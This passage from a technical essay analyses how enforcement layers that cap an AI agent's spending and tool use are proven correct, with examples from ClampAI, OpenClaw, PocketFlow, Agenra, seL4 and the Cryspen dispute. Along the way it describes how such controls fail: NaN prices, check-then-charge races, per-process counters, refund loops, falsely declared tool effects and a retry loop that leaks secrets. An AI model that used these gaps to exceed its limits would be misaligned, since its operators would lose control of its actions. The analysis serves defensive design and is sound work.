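The right half means that the amount charged is at most B. The left half relates that amount to the calls that have run. In the transition system, the two totals were equal because a single step both charged for a call and ran it. The code charges in line 7 and runs the tool in line 8, so `spent` is briefly larger than the total for the calls that have run.

Both totals start at 0, so the invariant holds initially. A proposal can then take six paths, assuming the code runs according to Python's rules.

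1. The tool is not on the list. Line 6 returns a refusal without looking up a cost, and nothing changes.
2. The tool is on the list, but its cost would take the total above B. Line 6 again returns a refusal, and nothing changes.
3. The tool is on the list but has no entry in the cost table. The lookup raises an error, which releases the lock and leaves the function before line 7. Nothing changes and nothing runs.
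4. The proposal passes the test, line 7 charges for it, and the tool runs and returns a result.
5. The proposal passes and pays, but the tool raises an error partway through. The charge stays.
6. The proposal passes and pays, but its thread dies before line 8. The layer has charged for a call that never happened.

On the last three paths, the test in line 6 was false, so `spent` plus the cost was at most B. Line 7 stores that sum, because the lock stops other proposals from changing `spent` in between. So `spent` ≤ B still holds. Line 8 is outside the lock and several tools may run at once, but each call's cost is added to `spent` before the call starts. `spent` therefore includes the cost of every call in `started`, and if no cost is negative, the total for those calls can't exceed `spent`.

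If the invariant is true at the start of any path, it is still true at the end. By induction, it holds after any number of proposals, and the declared costs of the calls that run never add up to more than B. The proof for the list of permitted tools needs no induction, because a proposal can reach line 8 only by passing the test in line 6.

### A limit on the number of steps

The same counter limits how many calls an agent can make. Suppose every permitted action costs at least c, with c above zero. After n paid calls the counter stands at nc or more, and it is never above B:

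```
n·c ≤ spent ≤ B,   so   n ≤ B/c
```

With a $10 budget and a minimum cost of $0.01 per call, the agent can make at most 1,000 calls. In the example, the cheapest tools cost $1 per call, so the limit is ten.

This bound counts only calls that spend budget. A refusal is free in the ten-dollar layer, so an agent could request `delete_files` forever and the loop would never end. ClampAI, which claims that its loop terminates, also stops the loop after too many rejections in a row or when no affordable action is left. If the loop ends at the k-th consecutive rejection and allows at most N paid steps, the total is at most (N + 1)k steps. With 1,000 paid steps and k = 5, the limit is 5,005 steps, well above the 1,000 that the budget alone suggests. The bound also doesn't limit time, because one call can hang.

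The derivation fails if the designer adds a rollback that undoes an action in the layer's records and returns its cost to the budget. An agent could then request a $3 summary, have it rolled back, and request it again. The counter would never pass $3, but the provider would bill for every summary. `spent` ≤ B still holds, but `started` ≤ `spent` fails at the first refund, and so does the bound on steps. A proof therefore has to specify whether it bounds spending before or after refunds. ClampAI has a rollback method that refunds budget, but one of its claims is that spent budget does not return. These are consistent only if the "gross" total in that claim does not subtract refunds.

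### ClampAI's eight claims

ClampAI calls its central component the safety kernel. The kernel checks a proposed action's cost against a minimum and against the remaining budget, then checks the step limit. Next it applies the action's declared changes to a copy of the recorded state and tests the operator's rules on the copy. It commits the result only if every check passes. The project makes eight claims about the kernel.

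| Claim | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Total spending never exceeds the budget | Proven |
| T2 | The loop ends, given a finite budget and a minimum cost above zero | Conditional |
| T3 | Every declared invariant holds in every state the kernel allows | Proven |
| T4 | Gross spending never falls, short of an explicit reset | Proven |
| T5 | A rejected action leaves state and budget as they were | Proven |
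| T6 | The log only grows, and tampering with it is detectable | Proven |
| T7 | Rolling back a reversible action restores the earlier state exactly | Proven |
| T8 | A designated emergency action can always run, whatever the budget | Conditional |

"Conditional" means proven under stated assumptions. For weaker features of the library, "empirical" marks results measured on test suites, and "heuristic" marks best-effort components with no formal guarantee. Sorting claims this way is good practice, but many projects describe everything they offer as guaranteed.

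According to ClampAI, a "proven" claim holds "unconditionally by construction", but the project's own list of exclusions contradicts this. The guarantees cover only what an action declares to the kernel, and the ordinary thread lock does not protect state that several processes share. ClampAI also lists deliberate manipulation of Python's memory as a bypass that it only partly prevents. T1 fails if someone overwrites the counter, so it has a condition just as T2 does. The operator meets T2's condition by choosing a setting, whereas T1's conditions concern the environment the program runs in.

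Two of the other "proven" claims also depend on conditions. T6 relies on SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of each log entry and the one before it. No one has found two entries with the same fingerprint, but nobody has proven that finding them is infeasible. Anyone who can replace the whole log can also recompute every fingerprint, so detecting the replacement requires a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint. T3 is too broad as worded, because it can hold only for invariants marked as blocking. If an operator marks an invariant as "monitoring" instead, the kernel logs a violation but lets the action through.

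ClampAI also describes its guarantees as covering "the formal model", so "unconditionally" may mean "for every sequence of actions inside the model". The label is defensible for T1 in that sense, but an operator will probably understand it differently. An accurate description of T1 would be that the budget holds for every sequence of actions within one process, provided that only the kernel writes to the counter.

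### What the argument takes for granted

The proof for the eight lines used several facts that it never stated, and code-path arguments in general tend to leave the same ones out:

- The author found every path, including the ones that exceptions create.
- Numbers in the program behave like real numbers.
- One lock covers the check and the charge together.
- No other code in the process alters the counter.
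- The layer runs in a single process.

The first is hard to meet even in a small program. The package atomic-agents-stack offered a daily spending cap and was supposed to reserve the estimated cost of a whole batch of parallel helpers before starting them. DevGuard's security advisory *GHSA-j659-8xh6-5pq5* (2026) describes the failure. One function looked up the model's price in a fixed table and used zero for any missing model. Another returned early when the amount to reserve was zero or less. Each helper then read the same total from disk, which left room for its own call, so together the helpers could exceed the cap.

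This failure could occur without an attack. An operator with a self-hosted model and a daily cap would have had no working cap for such a batch. According to the advisory, a caller could also steer a helper to an unknown model name. Another function in the same package already handled missing prices correctly by using a fallback price. A path-by-path argument could have exposed the defect, because the early return needs its own case and nothing in that case keeps the batch within the cap. An author who dismissed that case as "nothing to reserve" would still have missed the defect.

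### A cost that is not a number

The following failure is constructed. Suppose the operator replaces the cost table in line 3 with a price file, and the entry for a search is NaN. This is a special value, short for "not a number", that floating-point arithmetic uses for undefined results. Python's standard reader for JSON, a common file format, accepts it by default. Any sum that includes NaN is NaN, and every test of whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to something comes out false. With the counter at $7, the layer behaves like this:

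```
proposal      spent + cost       above 1000?   result   spent afterwards
search        700 + NaN = NaN    false         runs     NaN
summarise     NaN + 300 = NaN    false         runs     NaN
send_email    NaN + 100 = NaN    false         runs     NaN
```

One bad price lets the search through and disables the budget check for every later call. The list of permitted tools still works, and the program reports no error.

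The proof wrongly infers that `spent` plus the cost is at most B because the test for "greater than B" came out false. This step is valid for real numbers but not for floating-point numbers, since NaN is neither greater than B nor at most B. Most people checking the proof on paper would accept the step without noticing that it depends on the type of number.

Turning the test around fixes this case:

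```
6          if not (tool in permitted and spent + cost[tool] <= B): return refusal
```

The layer now runs a call only if the comparison is true, so it refuses any call whose cost is NaN and never adds the NaN to the counter. Replacing NaN with zero would be a worse repair because the search would then be free.

The new test still accepts negative prices. An action that costs −$3 lowers the counter and frees money for other calls. The formal policy still holds, since the declared costs add up to at most $10, but the agent can make any number of calls. The layer should therefore check at startup that the budget and all prices are finite and that every price is above zero.

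Developers have made errors of this type in real software. Microsoft's *Security* page for one of its toolkits describes a flaw in CostGuard, a component meant to stop an organisation's agents once they pass a budget. If the budget settings contained NaN, infinity or a negative number, agents could keep running past the threshold. Microsoft rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it by rejecting such values.

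Ordinary rounding does less damage. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly above 0.3, so a layer with a budget of 0.3 would refuse a call costing 0.2 after one costing 0.1, even though the two fit the budget exactly. ClampAI calculates its step limit by dividing the budget by the minimum cost and rounding down. For a budget of 0.3 and a minimum of 0.1, this gives 2 instead of 3 in plain Python. Both errors are on the safe side, but other numbers can produce unsafe ones. Counting in whole cents avoids the rounding problem, and Python's integers can grow without limit. Many other languages store integers in a fixed number of bits, so a sum that is too large can wrap around to a small one. Khan's cap theorem therefore assumes that every budget is below 2⁶³ of its units.

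### Two threads between check and charge

The second constructed failure involves a lock that works perfectly. A programmer wants to hold the lock as briefly as possible and splits the check from the charge:

```
with lock: ok = tool in permitted and spent + cost[tool] <= B
if not ok: return refusal
with lock: spent = spent + cost[tool]
return run(tool, arguments)
```

Every access to `spent` holds the lock, so a reviewer who asks only whether the lock protects the counter would approve this version. But with the counter at $7, two threads can each request a $3 summary in this order:

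```
step   thread 1                       thread 2                       spent
1      checks 700 + 300: allowed                                     700
2                                     checks 700 + 300: allowed      700
3      charges 300                                                   1000
4                                     charges 300                    1300
```

Both summaries run. The counter shows the overspending, unlike in the earlier failure with the missing lock, so the invariant itself is false. The faulty step in the proof is that the charge stores the same sum that the check tested, which is true only if nothing can happen between the check and the charge.

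The possible overspend grows with the number of threads. If k threads each check the budget B before any of them charges for a call of cost c, total spending can reach B + (k − 1)c. Twenty threads requesting $3 summaries could bring total spending to $67 on a $10 budget.

The race can also occur on a single thread. The faulty Python version in Khan's delegation test used asyncio, where tasks take turns on one thread and a task gives up its turn while it waits for a reply. Three child agents shared a cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and every call cost 23 units. All three passed the check before any had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69. In the safe Python version, a task reserved 31 units under the lock before calling the model and returned the unused part afterwards. Only one child could make its call, because two reservations of 31 exceed 60, although two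 actual calls would have fitted under the cap.

Khan also varied the cap. The faulty version overspent exactly when three calls together cost more than the cap, so it looked correct with a cap of 69 or 100. A developer who tested it with a high cap would have missed the fault, which would have appeared when an operator lowered the cap.

The introductory example for ConstrAI, ClampAI's earlier name, calls `evaluate` to get an approval and then `execute` to carry out the action. Two threads can exceed the budget this way if `execute` relies on the earlier approval instead of repeating the budget check under the lock. ClampAI also has a single method that checks and commits in one locked step, which is the better choice for a program with several threads.

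### Other writers and other processes

The proof also depends on line 7 being the only code in the process that changes `spent` after the start, which Python doesn't enforce. A plug-in, a debugging tool or a careless import could set `spent` to zero, and the eight lines wouldn't detect it. Anyone making a code-path argument must therefore search the rest of the process for code that can change `spent`. That search is not enough if anything in the process runs text from the agent as Python code, because the agent can then supply new code that changes `spent`.

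The question also arises for ClampAI's recorded state, because the caller passes that state to the kernel with each action. For example, a rule might permit at most 100 emails, with the count kept in the state. The kernel can correctly reject any action that would raise the count it receives from 100 to 101. But if a faulty caller passes in a count of 0 every time, and the kernel doesn't compare the state with its own records, the agent can send 1,000 emails while T3 holds for each state separately. Without such a comparison, the limit holds over a whole run only if the caller always passes back the state that the kernel last returned. The budget is safer in this respect because the kernel keeps that counter itself.

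The proof assumes that the layer runs as a single process. This assumption can easily fail, because web applications often run as several copies of one program to handle more requests. If an operator starts four copies of the layer with the $10 limit, each copy has its own `spent` and its own lock. The agents can then spend a total of $40, even though the proof is still correct for each copy.

Sharing one counter solves this but can delay calls. Microsoft notes in its description of a cost-control wrapper for agents that reading the counter takes practically no time within a single process, but that with several processes the strict version needs a network request to a shared store before every call. By default, the wrapper instead reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared store just after the call. Two processes can then both approve a call based on an old count, which is the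 same failure as with two threads. ClampAI offers a shared-memory counter for several processes on one machine but doesn't support budgets across machines.

### How much such an argument is worth

For a layer as small as the example, making the argument takes an afternoon and needs no special tools. Anyone who can read the code can check it, and each step refers to a particular line.

Arguing from code paths also finds real mistakes. Anyone writing out the paths has to consider what happens when a tool has no price or a call fails halfway. Doing so would also expose the problem with the earlier retry rule. Even the two constructed failures show some of the method's value, because each breaks the written proof at an identifiable step.

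The weakness of these arguments is that a person has to notice the mistake. The false step about NaN looks like ordinary algebra, and no program checks it. An author who believes the code is correct will tend to read each path as he intended it to work.

Arguing path by path gets harder as code grows. A function with ten independent yes-or-no branches in a row has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. Authors therefore group paths that behave alike, and any wrong grouping leaves a case unchecked. Alternative versions of the same component also need separate arguments. ClampAI has a second kernel for asynchronous programs, with a different kind of lock, and claims that all eight guarantees carry over. That lock coordinates tasks taking turns on one thread and isn't designed to protect a counter from several threads, so the first kernel's proof doesn't automatically apply to the second.

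Most importantly, the argument applies to only one version of the code. If someone later adds retries inside `run`, the left half of the invariant fails, but the proof in the documentation stays the same. A project can reduce this risk if its developers remember to keep the check and the charge in one short function, list the paths beside it, and write a new argument whenever that function or `run` changes.

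A compiler can do some of the checking. Khan's library includes nine programs that each misuse a budget, for example by copying it or spending it twice, and its tests pass only if the Rust compiler rejects all nine. If a later change made budgets copyable, the next test run would fail. These tests cover the bookkeeping but not the cap. The cap depends on a single subtraction, which Khan describes as trivially proven, assuming Rust's integers work as documented.

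## Models and machine-checked proofs

A person checking a proof on paper can accept a false step, like the one about NaN. Software can do the checking instead. A model checker tries every state of a finite description of the layer, and a proof checker such as Lean or Dafny verifies every step of a written proof. Both tools check only what someone has written for them, which may differ from the program that runs.

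### Exploring every state of a finite model

A model checker begins at the starting state of a transition system and applies every permitted step. It does the same from each new state it reaches until no new ones remain. If a state breaks the required condition, the tool prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample.

The ten-dollar layer is tiny by this standard. Its tools cost $1, $1 and $3, so the counter is always a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. In each of these 11 states, the agent can propose one of the three permitted tools or something else, which makes 44 cases. Checking all 44 covers runs of any length, because a longer run only revisits the same states. Adding the total declared cost of the allowed calls to the state still leaves 11 reachable states, because that total always matches the counter.

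A larger model could represent the faulty version that checks under the lock, releases it, and charges later. It needs two threads, with the check and the charge as separate steps. In the shortest counterexample, which has eight steps, two summaries go through one after the other and bring the counter to $6. Both threads then check another summary against $6 before either charges, and the two charges bring the counter to $12. A model checker can find this order of events without anyone thinking of it in advance, but someone has to put two threads in the model, because no violation occurs with one.

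The result holds only for the numbers in the model, here a $10 budget, three prices and two threads. The number of cases also grows quickly when the model has to remember the order of past actions. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes enumerating every sequence of tool requests up to a fixed length. With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are 11⁸ sequences of eight requests, or about 210 million. A ninth request raises the number to 2.4 billion. Shivakumar and colleagues measured similar growth on a report-sending task with six tools. Searching all runs of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, and searching all runs of up to eight took 154 seconds. A search with such a limit can't rule out a violation in a longer run.

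### OpenClaw's models

The OpenClaw project, which develops an open-source agent framework formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, publishes model checks of this kind. The models are written in TLA+, a language for describing transition systems, and explored with a tool called TLC. According to OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)*, they cover the highest-risk paths: authorisation, separation of users' sessions, control over tools, and unsafe configuration. One claim is that a command runs on a connected machine only if it is on a list of allowed commands and, where the operator requires approval, someone has given it a single-use approval.

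The project lists 18 checks that should pass and 17 that should fail. Each check in the second group uses a model with a deliberate, realistic bug, and TLC must produce a counterexample for every one. For example, OpenClaw caps the number of pending pairing requests, which control who can message the agent directly. The sound model checks the cap and performs the write together under a lock. The broken model does them as separate steps, so two overlapping requests can exceed the cap, just as two threads could exceed the ten-dollar budget.

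The broken models help expose checks that would pass even if the design were wrong. If the model could not represent overlapping requests, or if the condition were trivially true, the broken version would pass too, and the developers would notice. A counterexample in the broken model shows that the model is detailed enough to represent the bug, but not that the real code is free of it.

OpenClaw states that the models are not a proof of the full TypeScript implementation and that the two can stop matching. Changes to the main code don't automatically trigger the checks. The models' README, *clawdbot formal models*, describes a partial remedy, a script that extracts the groups and alternative names of tools from a TypeScript file for comparison with the model. This comparison would reveal a renamed tool but not a changed `if` statement elsewhere in the code.

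Outsiders also have trouble repeating the checks. An earlier version of the page, Moltbot's *Formal Verification (Security Models)*, explained how to download and run the models, but the current page says their repository is no longer publicly reachable. Readers therefore have to rely on the project's own list of which checks pass and fail.

### Refinement

A proof can cover every budget and every price at once, because they appear in it as symbols. It can also establish refinement, which means that every step in a more detailed description of the layer matches a step permitted by a simpler one.

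Suppose a programmer decides to store the money left instead of the money spent. The abstract system keeps the counter u from before, and the concrete one keeps a balance r:

```
abstract:  u starts at 0;  run t if t is in P and u + c(t) ≤ B;  u becomes u + c(t)
concrete:  r starts at B;  run t if t is in P and c(t) ≤ r;      r becomes r − c(t)
relation:  r = B − u
```

Both systems refuse any other proposal and leave the number unchanged. At each step, the policy requires that only a permitted tool runs, that its declared cost does not exceed what is left, and that the record changes by exactly that cost.

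Moon and Varshney require three conditions for refinement. Here is each of them with its proof for the balance.

- R1, the start: the two starting states are related. Here r = B and u = 0, so r = B − u.
- R2, each step: if two states are related and the concrete system takes a step, the abstract system can take a step for the same action, with a matching event, and the new states are again related. If the concrete layer runs t, then c(t) ≤ r = B − u, so u + c(t) ≤ B and the abstract layer runs t too. Afterwards r − c(t) = B − (u + c(t)). If the concrete layer refuses, the abstract layer refuses for the same reason.
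- R3, the policy: whenever two steps match and the abstract step satisfies its policy, the concrete step satisfies its own. Here the cost fits into B − u, which is the same number as r, and both records change by c(t).

Every step of the concrete layer must correspond to a step in the abstract model, but the model may permit steps that the concrete layer never takes. Proving only the converse would not establish safety, because the concrete layer could do everything the model permits and also take unsafe steps that the model forbids.

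The retry rule from earlier fails R2. A concrete step that makes four search calls and deducts $1 produces an event containing four calls, and no abstract step produces such an event. The proof checker would reject the proof at this point.

### The containment theorem

Moon and Varshney's main theorem combines refinement with havoc semantics, under which the agent may propose any action. If every run of the abstract system satisfies the abstract policy for every sequence of actions, and the concrete system refines the abstract one in the sense of R1 to R3, then every run of the concrete system satisfies the concrete policy, whatever agent chooses the actions.

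The proof is a short induction:

1. Take any agent and any run of the concrete system with that agent.
2. By R1, the concrete starting state is related to the abstract one.
3. Suppose that the states are related after i steps. By R2, the next concrete step has an abstract partner with the same action, and the states after it are related again.
4. Repeating this builds a complete abstract run with the agent's own actions.
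5. By the first assumption, each step of that abstract run satisfies the abstract policy.
6. By R3, each step of the concrete run satisfies the concrete policy.

The theorem itself is easy. The hard work lies in establishing its assumptions for a particular layer, and Dafny checks that part.

A corollary extends the result to a deployed system if effect exclusivity holds, meaning that the layer mediates every effect and the model has an event for each one. If the layer records "read a file" while the tool also uploads the file, the corollary does not apply, because no event in the model represents the upload.

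### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow's main loop, which passes control from one part of a workflow to the next. The agent has four types of action, and the policy has three rules: file reads stay inside the workspace folder, only listed tools run, and the loop stops at a fixed number of steps. Language models wrote the specification and the proofs, and Dafny checked the proofs. Dafny rejects false proofs, but it can accept a specification that omits something important.

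The pipeline was run four times on two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. The step that writes the safety property had access to the source code in some runs but not in others. Dafny accepted every final proof, and checking took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. These are small programs, and it is still unknown whether the method works for a framework with dozens of action types.

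One of the accepted specifications contained the empty safety rule discussed earlier under circular definitions. The document workflow had a list of permitted documents, but the property template had no fields for documents. Its closest fields were a record of tool calls and a list of permitted tools. Without access to the code, the language model treated each reading of a document as a tool call, so the rule about permitted tools had something to check. With access, it identified the mismatch and left the record of tool calls empty, so the specification did not restrict which documents the agent read.

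The automatic check that inserts a plausible mistake missed the empty rule because it puts the mistake in the proof file, where it affects other parts of the argument and never tests that rule. A deliberately broken workflow in OpenClaw's style that reads a forbidden document would have revealed the problem, because the rule would still have held. Moon and Varshney suggest a related check, that each rule applies to something in at least one reachable state.

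### How far "universal" reaches

Moon and Varshney rank safety methods by the strongest guarantee each can give. They call only containment verification "universal" and class sandboxes as "empirical". "Universal" is accurate for the agent's actions, since the theorem covers all of them, but less accurate for the deployed software. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the concrete system in the theorem is an operational state machine, not the running Python.

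The path from the specification to a running process has four links:

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| The operational state machine refines the specification | Dafny proof |
| The executable Dafny code follows the state machine | Dafny checks a contract for each method |
| The generated Python follows the Dafny code | Trust in the Dafny compiler, plus tests |
| The running process has no effects outside the model | Assumption |

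In tests, the generated Python received a mix of permitted and forbidden actions and recorded only permitted events. This evidence is empirical under Moon and Varshney's ranking. Compared with an ordinary sandbox, the path from specification to process therefore has stronger support at the specification end and similar support at the process end. The guarantee also applies only to the Python that Dafny generates, so it doesn't cover an operator who installs the original PocketFlow package, which is different code.

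Their case against relying on sandboxes alone includes a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Generated Python may well run on the same kernel, but an agent limited to four narrow actions is much less likely to reach such a flaw than one that runs its own code in a sandbox. This advantage comes from the narrow interface, so a layer with the same interface but without any proof would have it too.

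### Agenra and proofs about the functions that run

In Agenra, the Lean functions that the proofs describe are compiled and make the decisions at run time. Python receives a call from the agent and forwards it to a Lean process, which checks the policy and deducts from the quota before Python invokes the tool. These functions have no separate model that could diverge from the code. Shivakumar and colleagues report that workflows of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds with the Lean core, up to twice as long as with a Python version.

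Many of the proofs concern changes to a policy. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, which the layer searches in order. The first allows the agent to delete object B, and the second allows it to delete object A. The agent can delete A and then B. If the operator widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses up that permission and the agent can no longer delete B, so the change blocks a legitimate workflow. The change also lets the agent delete A twice, once under each permission, which the original policy forbade.

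To certify a revision, Agenra looks for a relation between the old and new usage counters, similar to R1 and R2. The relation must hold between the starting counters, and for every charge that succeeds under the old permissions, a charge must also succeed under the new ones and preserve the relation. By induction, every sequence of calls that worked before still works, however long it is. Python proposes the relation and Lean checks it, so a faulty proposal can't produce a false certificate.

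On 51 revisions that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, the checks certified all 21 that kept every workflow and none of the 30 that lost one. Sixteen of the 21 could be certified from the form of the change alone, such as a higher quota or an added permission. The other five needed an explicit relation between counters. These results do not show how the checks would perform on real maintenance work. A refusal to certify is also inconclusive, because a harmless change can fail the test.

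A certificate also doesn't mean that a revision is safe. In the report-sending task, raising the quota from one email to two preserves every old workflow but also lets the agent send the report twice. A proof that the agent can still complete its old workflows doesn't rule out forbidden actions, so safety needs a separate proof.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on a real change to Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps with AI, which had raised its free quota from five messages to ten. Agenra certified the increase. When they ran Dyad's own quota functions, they found that Dyad returns quota after a failed message and resets it after a period of time, while their model does neither. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages within one period. Lean had checked the proof correctly, but only running the application revealed these limits.

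The proofs assume that calls happen one at a time. A lock enforces this by making each call wait until Lean has processed the previous call's result, so an agent can't run two slow searches in parallel through the same instance. The proofs also leave the surrounding Python in the trusted base. If Python mistranslated a quota of 1 as 10, the Lean core would enforce 10. Python must also run exactly the operation and arguments that Lean approved. A framework that catches Lean's refusal, logs it as an error and calls the tool anyway breaks complete mediation. Shivakumar and colleagues say that some proofs concern the deployed functions, others concern companion models, and none verifies the complete integration.

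*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents Lean proofs about the interpreter for LLMbda, a small language in which agents are written as programs. The interpreter runs those programs and calls the model. Every value carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted", and anything computed from it inherits the label. The main theorem limits how secret data can influence public results, even when agents write and run new code in the language.

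The LLMbda paper's critique of an earlier system, CaMeL, shows why the boundary of label tracking matters. CaMeL tracks labels inside its interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter retries failed runs. Whether the check blocks a run can depend on one bit of a secret, so a single run can leak that bit. LLMbda's theorem also permits this small leak, since it doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. In CaMeL, however, an attacker who can observe whether runs are blocked and trigger retries can use the untracked loop to extract the secret bit by bit.

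### What seL4's proofs assume

The operating system kernel seL4 has some of the most complete proofs of any running software. The proofs cover the C code and, for some processors, the compiled binary, so the compiler does not have to be trusted on those processors. They still depend on assumptions, which seL4's developers list in *What the Proofs Assume*.

- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct, and similar amounts on others.
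- The hardware works as the formal model describes, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a proper initial state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel.
- For the proof about secrets, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The developers know this to be false, because the proof does not cover timing.

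The assumption about devices has the same form as the assumption of complete mediation. A network card that writes directly to memory bypasses the kernel's protection, just as a plug-in with its own network connection bypasses an enforcement layer.

The proof depends on human judgement in one place. The kernel's memory can behave in unusual ways while the kernel rearranges it, so the developers prove a set of conditions under which it behaves normally. The proof checker can't verify that the set is complete. The developers write, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". A code-path argument has the same weakness, because people must judge whether its list of paths is complete.

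For ordinary kernel code, the tool ensures that no function becomes part of the trusted base unnoticed. According to *Which code is verified?*, a post on the project's forum, the proof starts from the kernel's entry points and follows every function they call, and it fails if any function has neither a proof nor an explicit assumption. The project still warns that seL4 has different proved properties on different platforms, and that users may expect behaviour that no proved property covers.

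An enforcement layer in Python normally runs on a much larger kernel without such proofs, and also depends on an interpreter and many libraries. A proof about the layer should therefore list more assumptions than seL4's does, and a short list probably omits some. The proof is still useful, because faults in the layer's own logic are probably easier for an agent to trigger than faults in a processor.

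### The dispute over Cryspen's verified code

Cryspen develops verified cryptographic software, and its library libcrux contains both verified and unverified code. In February 2026, the company became the subject of a public dispute. Symbolic Software, a rival firm, reported several flaws in libcrux in *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) and objected to the claim that the library offers "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software calls Cryspen "CE Labs" in its writing.

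Bhargavan (2026), the company's chief research scientist, replied for it in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He agreed that verified libraries have bugs, but said they were in the unverified parts, such as wrappers and platform-specific code. He drew on nine years with an older library, HACL*, which has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified support code. The team twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the support code. Bhargavan added that so far nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

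Symbolic Software published three findings the same day in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). All three concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys. The simplest is a rounding error in the specification. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, one adds N/2 before dividing and then drops the remainder. The function that decompresses a number divides by 2ᵈ, so the specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. It added 1664 instead, which is right for the neighbouring function that divides by 3329. With d = 1 and an input of 0, this gives:

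```
standard:       (0 × 3329 + 1)    / 2  =  0     after dropping the remainder
specification:  (0 × 3329 + 1664) / 2  =  832
```

Elsewhere, the specification omitted a conversion and added numbers in two incompatible formats. The third finding was a false statement, in a proof, that values up to 4095 always fit in a single bit.

A proof checker should have caught these errors, because a proof that the correct Rust code matches the wrong rounding rule can't succeed, and neither can a proof of the false statement about bits. According to Symbolic Software, the checker never ran these proofs. The build settings made it accept certain modules without checking their proofs, including modules that take a long time to verify, and no automated test turned on the full check. The project's status page nonetheless listed the affected modules as verified for correctness.

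Whether this refutes Bhargavan depends on what "verified code" means. By Symbolic Software's own account, the Rust code computes the right results in both places where the specification is wrong. But nobody could have known this from the proofs, because the checker had not run on them. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification again before it enters the library, which is hard to reconcile with settings that skip modules by default.

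Symbolic Software is not a neutral party. It says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, and it later released a competitor to one of Cryspen's libraries. However, its claims about the proofs refer to particular lines and settings that anyone can inspect.

Symbolic Software's founder later expanded the criticism into a paper, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which lists thirteen vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs, which supports Bhargavan's point that most bugs lie outside the verified part. In one of the nine, a 32-bit number wraps around to zero, so the software reuses a value that must occur only once. A spending counter can wrap around in the same way. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed considerably in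 how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) had extended the criticism to the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for proof.

The easiest step for the developer of an enforcement layer is to run the proof checker on every release, with no modules exempt. Proof languages let users mark a statement as accepted without proof, which is useful during development, but these marks are easy to forget. Agenra's build includes a check that rejects them, along with any axioms the project itself has added.

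### Four kinds of argument compared

The four methods differ in how much of the system they describe and in who or what checks the reasoning, so they do not form a simple ranking. A careful person working through the eight lines would catch the minus sign in line 6, but a machine-checked proof about a transition system does not cover that line. Khan's compile-time checks count as proof about running code, but only for the rule that nobody spends a budget twice.

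All four take the policy as given, and their guarantees cover the agent's effects on the world only if mediation is complete. The table lists what else each one relies on.

| Method | What it excludes if done correctly | What else it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Code-path argument | Violations on every path through the source text | The author's list of paths and reasoning; the language, libraries and machine; no interference from other code |
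| Model check | Violations in every state of a finite model, or in every run up to a fixed length | The checking tool; the choice of sizes and limits; the match between model and code |
| Proof of a model | Violations in the model for every run and every value the proof covers | The proof checker; the match between model and code |
| Proof of running code | Violations caused by design or coding errors in the proved functions | The proof checker, and that it ran on every proof; the compiler, unless a proof covers the binary; the runtime and hardware; the unproved code around the functions |

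## Tools and outside services

An enforcement layer can check every call an agent makes and still have a false record of what those calls did. Complete mediation ensures only that each effect comes from a call that passed the layer. A second assumption, faithful declaration, is that each of those calls does what the layer has on record for it. For an allowed call a, write D(a) for its declared effects and R(a) for its real ones:

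```
complete mediation:    every effect the agent causes is in R(a) for some allowed call a
faithful declaration:  R(a) ⊆ D(a) for every allowed call a
```

The layer's proof covers the declared effects. If the policy only sets limits, the two assumptions together extend the proof to the real effects, because a tool can't exceed a limit by doing less than it declares. Other policies also need tools to do everything they declare. Under the rule "delete files only after a backup", files could be lost if the backup tool saves less than it declares, just as they could if the deletion tool deletes more.

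### One declared deletion, a hundred real ones

ClampAI's documentation gives an example of a false declaration. An operator declares that an action adds 1 to a counter called `files_deleted`, and the kernel records one deletion even though the action's code deletes 100 files.

Suppose the operator has also set a rule that `files_deleted` may not exceed 5. The agent runs the action five times, deleting 500 files, and the kernel refuses the sixth run. Claim T3, about declared invariants, holds throughout because the counter never passes 5 and the model does not include the disk.

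The project sorts actions into four types. The table shows what three of its claims cover for each.

| Type of action | Budget (T1) | Rules on state (T3) | Rollback (T7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes recorded state only, such as adding 1 to `pages_written` | The declared cost | The recorded state | The recorded state |
| Real action with a proxy, such as sending an email and adding 1 to `emails_sent` | The declared cost | The counter | The counter |
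| Real action with no declared effect, such as a web request | The declared cost | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shell command with no declared effect | The declared cost | Nothing | Nothing |

A proxy is a recorded number that stands for something in the world. It is only as accurate as the operator's code for updating it. If one call can send an email to 50 people but adds only 1 to `emails_sent`, a limit of 100 permits up to 5,000 deliveries.

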